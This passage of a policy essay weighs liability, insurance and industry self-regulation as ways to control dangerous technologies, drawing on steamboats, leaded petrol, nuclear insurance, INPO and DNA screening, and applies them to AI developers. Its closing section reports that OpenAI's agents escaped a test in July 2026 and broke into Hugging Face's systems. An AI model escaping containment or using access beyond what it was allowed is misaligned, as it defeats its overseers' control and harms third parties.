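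Estimates from a different statistical model, designed for counts of events, also show that the Act reduced both explosions and deaths, but the coefficient is larger for explosions than for deaths, the reverse of the earlier result. The evidence is good enough to conclude that the Act of 1852 probably prevented many explosions, but not to put much faith in the figure of 83%.

### A safety device that failed

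The new system also had flaws. The Act required boilers to have alloy plugs that would melt and release steam if the metal became too hot. The Treasury favoured the Evans safety guard, which used the alloy to warn the engineer when a boiler was in danger. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that the Treasury had put the guard on hundreds of boats by 1855, although it apparently did not work well.

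Officials liked the guard because it worked without the engineer, who might be drunk or incompetent. The engineers called it an "intolerable nuisance" and resented losing control of their own machinery. Steamboat owners and some of the government's inspectors opposed it too, and by the early 1860s it had been abandoned. Supporters of markets can fairly say that officials preferred their own theory to the knowledge of people who worked with boilers every day. But the inspectors who opposed the guard were also part of the state, and the licensing and pressure tests survived the guard's failure.

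The Act of 1838 had contained a similar error. It required owners to replace the ropes in their boats' steering gear with iron rods or chains, which would not burn. The boats became so hard to steer that Congress dropped the rule in 1843.

### The victims were mostly on board

Steamboats are a favourable case for markets, because most of the people killed were passengers or crew. They had chosen to travel or work on the boat, and the owner needed their business or labour. An explosion also tended to wreck the boat, which gave the owner a reason to prevent it even if nobody sued.

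This pressure was still weak, because passengers could see which boat was fastest but few could judge the condition of a boiler. The crowd on the *Moselle* had come for speed. Explosions also harmed bystanders. When the *Knoxville* blew up at a New Orleans wharf in December 1850, Bernhardt says, one of her boilers tore through the cabin of a neighbouring boat and landed in the ladies' cabin of another.

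### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped "knock", the premature burning of fuel that wastes power and damages engines. Drivers got more power from each gallon, and carmakers could build more efficient engines. Leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey then formed a joint company, Ethyl, to sell the additive.

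The first victims of leaded petrol were the workers who made it. In October 1924 five men died and more than thirty fell ill at Standard Oil's plant in New Jersey, some of them after violent hallucinations. Workers also died at plants run by DuPont and General Motors. Newspapers covered the deaths widely, several places banned the fuel, and Ethyl suspended sales in 1925.

That May the Surgeon General, the head of the federal public health service, held a conference in Washington. The companies argued that the danger lay in the factories, where they could control it. Critics such as Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on industrial disease, feared that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The conference handed the question to a committee of scientists, who examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, over several months. In January 1926 the committee found no good grounds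 for a ban. It warned that wider use over many years might produce different results and called for more research.

Sales resumed that year. The Surgeon General set a voluntary limit of three cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, which was about as much as any refiner was using, so no refiner had to cut back. In the late 1950s he raised it to four. For most of this time the leading research on lead came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on industry money. He held that some lead in the body was natural and that small amounts did no harm. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this, arguing that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than people had before industry.

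No binding federal rule limited the lead in American petrol until the 1970s. Congress tightened limits on exhaust fumes in 1970, and carmakers chose to meet them with catalytic converters. Because lead ruins these converters, the Environmental Protection Agency required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974. It also ordered refiners, on health grounds, to cut the lead in leaded petrol, and reduced the limit sharply in 1985. A full ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

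In national health surveys, average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in the lead sold in petrol. This is better evidence than the steamboat record, because researchers measured the lead itself in thousands of people instead of relying on the date of a law.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated the damage to people living in the United States in 2015. They combined the blood surveys with census figures, used records of leaded petrol consumption to estimate exposure before the surveys began, and applied published estimates of how much childhood lead lowers IQ. They found that more than 170 million people had been exposed to high levels of lead as young children and that the population had lost about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born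 in the late 1960s had lost an average of nearly six points.

The total is uncertain. The earliest exposures are estimates, and blood tests don't show whether lead came from petrol, paint or water pipes, so some of the loss has other causes. The studies linking lead to IQ also compare children who may differ in other ways, though researchers try to adjust for this. Even if petrol caused only half of the loss, that would be more than 400 million IQ points. The estimate also leaves out heart disease, which many researchers consider another major effect of lead.

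### Why nobody fixed it sooner

The factory deaths of 1924 resembled a boiler explosion in that everyone knew who had died, where and why. The companies redesigned their plants and handled the additive more carefully, and such deaths became much rarer. But they kept selling a product that harmed far more people, none of whom could trace the harm to a seller.

A child who lost three IQ points had no way of knowing it. If her parents had known, even strict liability would not have helped them, because the lead came from the exhaust of thousands of cars and they could not have shown which refiner's lead she had breathed. Customers did not press refiners to remove the lead either. A driver who bought leaded petrol got better performance from his engine, while other people breathed nearly all of his exhaust. A refiner who left out the lead would have had to pay for another way to prevent knock,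 and few drivers would have paid more to protect strangers.

The market for leaded petrol was therefore stable in two senses. No refiner gained by being more careful than the rest, and the market lasted for about fifty years after the deaths that might have ended it. But it was not safe, since the total harm grew with the number of cars. On the western rivers, by contrast, steamboat travel was becoming safer per mile, but the deaths were so visible that Congress intervened twice within fifteen years.

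Public officials share the blame for leaded petrol. They approved it in 1926, failed to fund the research their own committee had asked for, and later loosened a limit that was already too weak. State ownership did not protect the public either. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021, and its state oil company was the supplier.

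## Whether liability and insurance can cover the largest losses

Steamboat owners who could not pay for the damage from an explosion had little reason to fear lawsuits. Insurance might solve this problem for other technologies, because insurers have more money than most firms and a reason to prevent the accidents they cover. But insurers avoid covering the losses most likely to bankrupt a firm.

### How an insurer makes a firm more careful, or less

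The chemical firm from the earlier example has a 2% yearly chance of doing $200 million of damage, and a $1 million safety system halves this chance. An insurer that covers the whole loss expects to pay $4 million a year without the system and $2 million with it. If the insurer can see whether the firm has the system, it can set the premium to match, and the firm saves $2 million in premiums by spending $1 million on safety. The insurer can act as a private regulator by setting premiums this way, sending an engineer to check that the system works, or refusing to cover a plant without one.

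If the insurer can't see the firm's precautions, it faces moral hazard. Partial cover can address this, but it leaves the firm with much of the loss. The system saves the firm 1% of the uninsured part of the loss, so the firm must bear $100 million, half the damage, before the system is worth its cost.

Firms are least likely to buy insurance when their neighbours most need them to have it. A firm with $60 million expects to lose at most $1.2 million a year, so it won't pay a $4 million premium, or even a $2 million one, unless the law requires it to. Insurance also doesn't work well without a threat of lawsuits. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) criticised a draft Californian report on AI for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of the harm they do.

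Evidence from car insurance is mixed on whether insurance reduces risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites one study that found strong signs of moral hazard among insured drivers and another in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. He asks when the second effect outweighs the first. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI risks and would gain if lawmakers took his advice. He says the company did not fund the research.

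Trout first asks what makes firms careless before they have insurance. They may be unable to pay for the harm, expect a government bailout, be racing a competitor, or have an overconfident founder. He then asks whether an insurer would be less prone to these faults than the firm, because only then can it improve matters. He expects insurance to help most where a rare, very large accident would hurt outsiders, because customers already press firms to prevent accidents that hurt customers.

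The second question is whether the insurer will make the effort to make its customers safer. Trout finds that insurers work harder on a few large policies than on many small ones, and that specialists do better than general insurers. Mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders, have the best record. Competition can weaken the effort, because an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a cheaper rival.

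A liability insurer can also cut its losses without preventing any harm, by helping its customers win in court. Trout gives the example of lawyers who hide damaging information after a computer break-in. He therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves less to argue about. Under negligence, courts often judge a firm by its industry's usual practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer the industry's standards to stay low.

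### Boilers that an insurer could inspect

Supporters of private regulation often cite the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Connecticut businessmen and engineers founded it in 1866, a year after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. They borrowed the idea from Manchester, England, where mill owners already paid an association to inspect their boilers.

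Hartford sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors visited each boiler regularly and occasionally had it emptied so they could climb inside, tap the plates with a hammer and look for rust, scale and cracks. They also checked the safety valve and pressure gauge. An owner who refused to make repairs could lose his cover. The company typically spent more on inspections than on claims. Its magazine, *The Locomotive*, described explosions around the country and listed the defects its inspectors had found.

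The effect on explosions is harder to judge. The company claimed that insured boilers rarely exploded, but it turned away the worst boilers, and careless owners were less likely to ask for an inspection. Nationally, explosions rose from fewer than two hundred a year around 1880 to roughly four hundred a year in the early 1900s, as factories installed many more boilers.

In 1905 a boiler with a hidden crack in a seam exploded, destroying a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killing 58 people. Massachusetts responded with binding rules on how to build boilers. A decade later the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model code, which many states wrote into law, and explosions became much rarer over the following decades. The decline can't be credited to the insurers or the law alone, because insurers' engineers had helped write the code and many states accepted insurers'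 inspections in place of their own.

Boilers were well suited to insurance because explosions were common enough for an insurer to learn from and seldom did enough damage to ruin it. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 boilers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding in a year, and an explosion costs $20,000. It expects ten explosions and $200,000 of claims a year, and in about nineteen years out of twenty there will be between four and sixteen explosions. If better inspections halve the rate, the insurer will know within a few years. The owner also has a reason to cooperate, since a bad boiler usually wrecks his own factory.

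Suppose an insurer covers 100 nuclear reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an accident costing $90 billion. The expected claims are $900 million a year, but in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other it owes more than it has. The insurer can learn very little from experience, because a century without an accident has a 37% chance if its estimate is right and still a 13% chance if accidents are twice as likely as it thinks.

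### What insurers would cover in 1957

When the American government invited electricity companies to build nuclear reactors, private insurers pooled their money and could offer $60 million of liability cover for a plant. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident it considered could do $7 billion of property damage, more than a hundred times as much. Electricity companies and reactor manufacturers were mostly unwilling to build on those terms.

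Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. It required owners of large reactors to buy the $60 million of private cover, committed the government to pay up to $500 million more, and capped everyone's liability at the combined $560 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with payments from the reactor owners, who now have to contribute after a serious accident at any reactor in the country.

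Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for one accident at a large reactor.

| Source of money | Most it would pay |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Owners of all 95 covered reactors, at $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| A 5% surcharge on the owners | about $0.75 billion |
| Total | about $16.3 billion |

If the damage exceeds the total, Congress decides whether to pay more and where the money will come from. Victims might also have to wait, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. At that rate, collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years.

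The total also depends on how many reactors are running. In 2005, the US Senate's *Senate Report 109-99* reported 103 covered reactors. At today's rate, the eight that have since left the pool would add almost $1.3 billion.

The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that the 2011 Fukushima accident, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public. It calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, with reactor owners paying once for each of the three reactors. If a single reactor did $90 billion of damage, the pool would cover 18%. Removing the cap would not by itself provide the rest. Japanese law set no limit on what Fukushima's owner owed, and the Japanese government still had to provide much of the money.

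### A subsidy or a workable pool

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because the owners don't pay for the worst accidents they might cause. Its value depends on a probability that nobody knows well. If an accident at a single reactor did $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion would be above the cap. If the yearly chance of that is 1 in 100,000, the cap is worth about $740,000 a year to the owner of one reactor, and if it is 1 in 10,000, $7.4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at $1.1 million a year in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The subsidy could therefore be smaller than the premium or several times larger.

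Defenders of the Act reply that it gives victims a more certain source of money than an ordinary lawsuit. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that the owner was careless. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. According to the NRC, the insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, out of $140 million available. Claims from an American nuclear accident have never exceeded the private insurance for the site, so nobody knows how well the owners' pool would work.

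The private part of the scheme seems to encourage care. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that writes this cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers worse run. Trout reports that its ratings agree fairly well with those of the NRC and the industry's safety institute. He also cites a 1981 study of the premiums, which implied that the insurers expected core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation. The government's best-known estimate was once in 20,000 years, and later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. Their accuracy is less impressive because the study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, when everyone had reason to be more pessimistic.

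The owners' pool gives a weaker incentive to be careful, because an owner pays the same $158 million per reactor whether the accident happens at its own plant or at someone else's. Losing its reactor would hurt a careless owner far more than this payment, and the NRC could also take away its licence.

Both readings of the Act are partly right. The pool has paid victims so far, but private insurers have hardly expanded their part of it, although Trout reports that the business has been profitable. The $500 million they offer today is less in real terms than the $60 million they offered in 1957 (nearly $700 million at 2025 prices).

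The federal government still covers part of the losses from the newest reactor designs. Reactors of less than 100 megawatts are not in the owners' pool. Their owners buy at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays for any further damage up to $560 million. Without a liability cap, compulsory insurance and government coverage, the American nuclear industry probably would not have existed, at least not in the 1950s.

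### Could AI companies pay?

Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance. The largest policies he found, for airlines and nuclear plants, were in the low billions, and a few companies hold several such policies. He also considered whether AI developers could pay $20 billion themselves, based on their finances in mid-2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, because both were losing money and would have had to raise more from investors just after a disaster.

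The test gives a different result in 2026. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), but it relied on unnamed sources, so the figure is uncertain. The table shows how many years of revenue each company would need to pay for three disasters. The last assumes a million deaths, each valued at $5.8 million, a figure American transport officials once used.

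| Harm to pay for | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, the limit of commercial cover | 1.5 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| $90 billion, as at Fukushima | 6.9 | 1.3 | 45 | 1.4 |
| $5.8 trillion, for a million deaths | 446 | 83 | 2,900 | 89 |

OpenAI or Anthropic would probably survive a $20 billion bill, though it would be painful. These companies spend enormous sums on computing, so they couldn't put all their revenue toward the bill, and investors might desert a company after a disaster. But OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*.

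A $5.8 trillion bill would bankrupt either of them. It is also about five times the $1.1 trillion that Trout gives as the spare capital of all American property and liability insurers. Noema points out that insurance does not solve the judgment-proof problem for disasters of this size.

The largest developers can therefore pay for most insurable losses themselves, and insurers won't cover losses beyond the developers' means. By mid-2025 Trout had already concluded that lack of money was not the main reason AI developers might be careless. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If he is right, the argument for insuring the largest developers depends on whether insurers can make them safer.

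### What insurers were selling in 2026

The insurance on sale covered far less than $20 billion. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, says that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offered up to $50 million of cover against errors by AI models, a tenth of the private cover for a single nuclear site. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in describing a shortage because he sells such insurance, but buyers and brokers also complain of one.

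Insurers were also trying to limit the AI losses they already covered by accident. Most ordinary business policies don't mention AI, and the broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under such policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. Of the three that National Law Review describes, the broadest removes injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI from a general liability policy. Another removes only advertising and similar claims, and the third applies to harm from products and finished work.

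By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion only allows an insurer to use it, and few policies contained one yet. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that it would advise clients to leave any insurer that excluded AI.

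Special AI policies don't necessarily fill the gap. Bloomberg Law found that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems the customer can't explain. Few companies can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers. Even policies without an AI exclusion would probably not pay for a catastrophe. Trout expects almost all of them to exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

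In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI accident, National Law Review reports. Lawyers list even remote dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an accident is. It is better evidence about the insurance market, which Anthropic knows as a customer. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company had given customers uncapped indemnities and that its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

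Some people in the industry want the government to provide a backstop, as it did for terrorism. Before September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then refused to cover terrorism at all. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price of cover per dollar insured rose more than 275-fold. Congress responded with a law that requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and the government to share the largest losses.

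A free backstop for AI would increase moral hazard. Trout suggests that the government charge for it according to the risk, which would work much like the tax Viscusi and Zeckhauser proposed for oil drilling. The government would then have to estimate the risk that private insurers had found too hard to price.

### Making developers buy insurance

Trout thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve almost nothing. If it applied to many companies and every kind of harm, and required only about $100 million of coverage, insurers would compete for customers and wait to see what went wrong. The largest developers would meet the requirement through captives, insurers that they own and that have no reason to be strict with them.

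He proposes a law that would apply only to the few companies at the frontier. Each would have to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes, including those that ordinary policies exclude. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength and could not be a captive, meaning one owned by the company it insures. No insurer sells such a policy, so the government would press the developers to form a mutual insurer, which they would own together. If they failed to, the government would force insurers to set up a joint pool like the one for nuclear risks.

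The insurers Trout spoke to suggested that even a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI developers would cost 6% to 10% of the sum insured each year, compared with about 0.3% for reactor owners. At that rate, a $2 billion policy for Anthropic would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or at most 0.3% of its revenue. A discount on that premium would hardly change the company's plans. An insurer would have more influence by refusing cover, since a developer without insurance would be breaking the law.

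The main critics of this approach are Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they describe how American officials once had the same hopes for cyber insurance, which pays for losses from computer break-ins. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and offer discounts to customers who used them.

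The cyber-insurance market grew, but insurers never learned to judge their customers' defences well. Many break-ins went unreported and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers mostly sent companies questionnaires instead of testing their systems. A company could truthfully answer that it used a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on revenue and industry, which gave companies little reason to spend more on security.

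Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still to insure. Companies rarely publicise harm done by their AI systems, and the systems change quickly. Because many businesses rely on the same few models, one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Cyber insurers faced a similar danger from shared operating systems and cloud services, and responded by excluding some catastrophes and limiting how much cover they sold.

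Others read the same history more favourably. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard practice. Trout makes a similar point and adds that insurers paid only about 32% of their cyber premiums in claims and related costs in 2017, despite two huge attacks that year. But insurers may have stayed profitable by charging high premiums and excluding many losses, without making anyone's computers safer. The authentication example is better evidence, although it suggests that insurers do best with precautions simple enough to state in one line of a contract, and nobody has yet found such a precaution against an AI system escaping its developer's control.

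Trout's proposal avoids some of the faults of cyber insurance. An insurer with four or five customers and billions of dollars at stake could examine each one closely, as American Nuclear Insurers does. But nuclear inspectors can return to the same reactor for decades, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months. Trout answers that a government agency would know no more than an insurer, because most of the experts work for the developers.

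Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulation would be extremely hard for many of the same reasons. They still want the state to require audits, tests and reports of harm, partly because insurers may avoid collecting details that victims could later use in court. A regulator doesn't have to put a price on a danger before ordering a company to test for it. The United States waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, ten years after the meeting that was supposed to get insurers to collect the data.

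A mutual would bring in the developers' own experts, but the developers would also own it. Each would have a reason to be strict with the others because it would share the cost of their accidents. But if four companies split a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $500 million, about three days' revenue for OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies that all want to release their next model quickly might accept that risk in exchange for lenient inspections.

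## Whether firms keep to standards they set themselves

A mutual insurer for AI developers would have to be strict with the developers that own it. American nuclear operators have been in a similar position since 1979, when they set up an organisation to inspect and grade their plants. Supporters of self-regulation often cite this organisation as their best example. Critics point to the chemical industry, whose members adopted safety and pollution codes in the 1980s and at first left each firm to check its own compliance.

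### Nuclear operators inspecting one another

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 melted much of a reactor's core. President Carter's commission of inquiry blamed poor training and management as well as equipment, and urged the industry to set higher standards and police them. That December the industry opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every company that ran a power reactor joined. Its first president, who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of its early staff came from the navy.

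INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. Some members are INPO staff and others work for other operators, so they know what a well-run plant looks like. They spend about two weeks watching control-room crews, following maintenance jobs and reading records. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

Joseph Rees, a political scientist, gave the standard account of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that one more bad accident, at any plant, could end the whole industry. INPO kept its ratings from the public, but Rees describes a private yearly meeting at which its president showed the chief executives each company's rating, by name. An executive who had ignored his engineers' warnings could see his company at the bottom of the list in front of his peers.

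The operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants themselves. It requires its customers to belong to INPO and takes their marks into account when it sets premiums.

These pressures did not always work. INPO's inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO acted most forcefully after that. Early in 1988 its president wrote to the directors of the company that owned the plant, condemning its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Rees treats this as proof that INPO could discipline a member, but he also argues that operators listened to INPO partly because the NRC stood behind it.

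### How much safer did the plants become?

The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The average radiation dose to each plant's workforce fell by more than half over the 1980s. Plants also ran for more of the year, producing 56% of their maximum output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and crews gained experience. Some of the later improvement had commercial causes. Many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, and a few large companies bought up reactors. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, link those changes to a 10%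 rise in the plants' operating performance.

High output is also an imperfect sign of safety, because a plant can run longer by putting off inspections. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio persuaded the NRC to let it delay an inspection shutdown until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. INPO and the NRC had visited the plant over several years without stopping the damage.

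Critics object most to INPO's secrecy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued to obtain reports that INPO had given to the NRC, and lost in 1992. INPO's defenders say that plant staff admit mistakes more freely if what they say will not be published. That is plausible, but the secrecy leaves people who live near a reactor unable to check the inspectors' work. It also limits Rees's study, which relied heavily on interviews with people in the industry.

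Even so, INPO probably did some good. The improvement was large and began soon after INPO started work, and the marks gave chief executives information about their plants that they had lacked. The operators could also afford to comply. Most were then local monopolies with prices set by a state commission, so a company that spent more on training could usually recover the money from its customers and did not risk losing them to a cheaper rival.

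### The chemical industry's codes

In December 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people living nearby. An American company, Union Carbide, controlled the plant. Like the nuclear operators, chemical companies feared that the public would blame all of them. Canadian producers launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made it a condition of membership in 1988.

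Members accepted ten principles and six codes of practice, which covered matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Each firm reported its own progress, and the programme did not require outside inspectors to check the reports. During the programme's first decade, the association did not expel members for falling short.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which American plants have had to report their releases of listed chemicals since 1987. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate. They used these scores to compare the progress of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996.

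Members cut their emissions more slowly than non-members did, so a member could truthfully announce large reductions while falling behind the rest of the industry.

Membership was not random, and the firms that joined might have made slower progress in cutting pollution even without the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used statistical methods to compare members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. They found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Plants in their sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of progress.

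The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. The codes seem to have helped firms do what was already in their interest, which would explain both findings. An explosion can destroy a firm's own plant and injure its staff, while routine emissions mostly harm neighbours who may never trace an illness to their source.

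Responsible Care may also have weakened a reason for firms to be careful. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Michael Barnett and Andrew King (2008) found that an accident at one chemical company tended to lower the share prices of others, and that this effect was smaller after the programme began. A shared reputation gives firms a reason to police one another, so a programme that reassures investors without changing firms' emissions removes some of that pressure.

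From 2005, the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. The pollution and accident studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger end in 2001, so they do not measure the effect of the audits. Later comparisons are harder to interpret because members also adopted a security code after the attacks of September 2001, and the federal government imposed security rules on chemical plants in 2007.

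Evidence from ISO 14001, a similar scheme, suggests that certification can help. Firms usually hire outside auditors to certify that they meet this international standard for environmental management. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found that certified American plants cut their toxic emissions more than comparable uncertified plants. But these auditors mainly check whether a firm has proper procedures, and a firm can follow its procedures and still pollute.

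### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a different problem, because the danger comes from their customers. A laboratory submits a genetic sequence online and receives the DNA by post. Most buyers do ordinary research, but someone could order parts of a dangerous virus.

In 2009 several of the largest sellers of synthetic genes formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure for screening orders. Members check who the customer is and compare each ordered gene with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. If a gene matches, a biologist decides whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

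Screening costs money and slows orders, and honest customers gain almost nothing from it. The cost has become harder to absorb as DNA has become cheaper. If screening costs $5 an order on average, that is 1% of the price of a thousand-base gene that sells for $500, but more than 6% if the same gene sells for $80. At the lower price, a seller who skips the check can offer a noticeable discount.

A market share of 80% also protects the public less than the same share would in nuclear power. If four fifths of nuclear plants improve their safety, the risk of an accident falls at all of those plants. But a person who wants to make a weapon can choose his supplier, and he needs only one that doesn't check. He can also avoid the consortium by using a small machine that lets a laboratory make its own DNA.

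Companies that screen orders can still miss dangerous ones. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 of the suppliers had sent them. The test shows that common voluntary standards left large gaps, although buying such fragments was legal. The test required expertise, so it doesn't show that an amateur could have made the virus.

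American policy has relied on the government's power as a customer. A framework published in 2024 told researchers with federal money to buy only from companies that screened their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. At the start of 2026, no federal law required companies to screen all their orders. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025. Several consortium members have supported legal requirements, much as western steamboat owners supported licences for engineers, because a law would bind competitors who skip the checks.

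### What AI developers promised

Leading AI developers first made joint promises at the Biden White House in July 2023. Seven companies signed, eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included having outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities and protecting the models from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and each scored at least 60%. A low score could mean that a company had broken its promise or only that it had not disclosed what it was doing. The scorers could not tell which, because the pledges were often vague and there was no system for monitoring them.

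At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, describing the risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below that level of risk. Some missed the deadline, and Elon Musk's company xAI met it only with a draft.

Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own in 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race model of Armstrong and his colleagues predicts this behaviour, since in it the strongest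 team takes only as much care as its lead allows.

Anthropic changed its earlier promise after less than three years and didn't need anyone's permission to do so. By contrast, a member of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that wants easier inspections has to persuade the other operators, and its insurer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would still monitor it.

### The pauses of 2026

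Both OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless held back work several times in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, justified stronger safeguards by citing this incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

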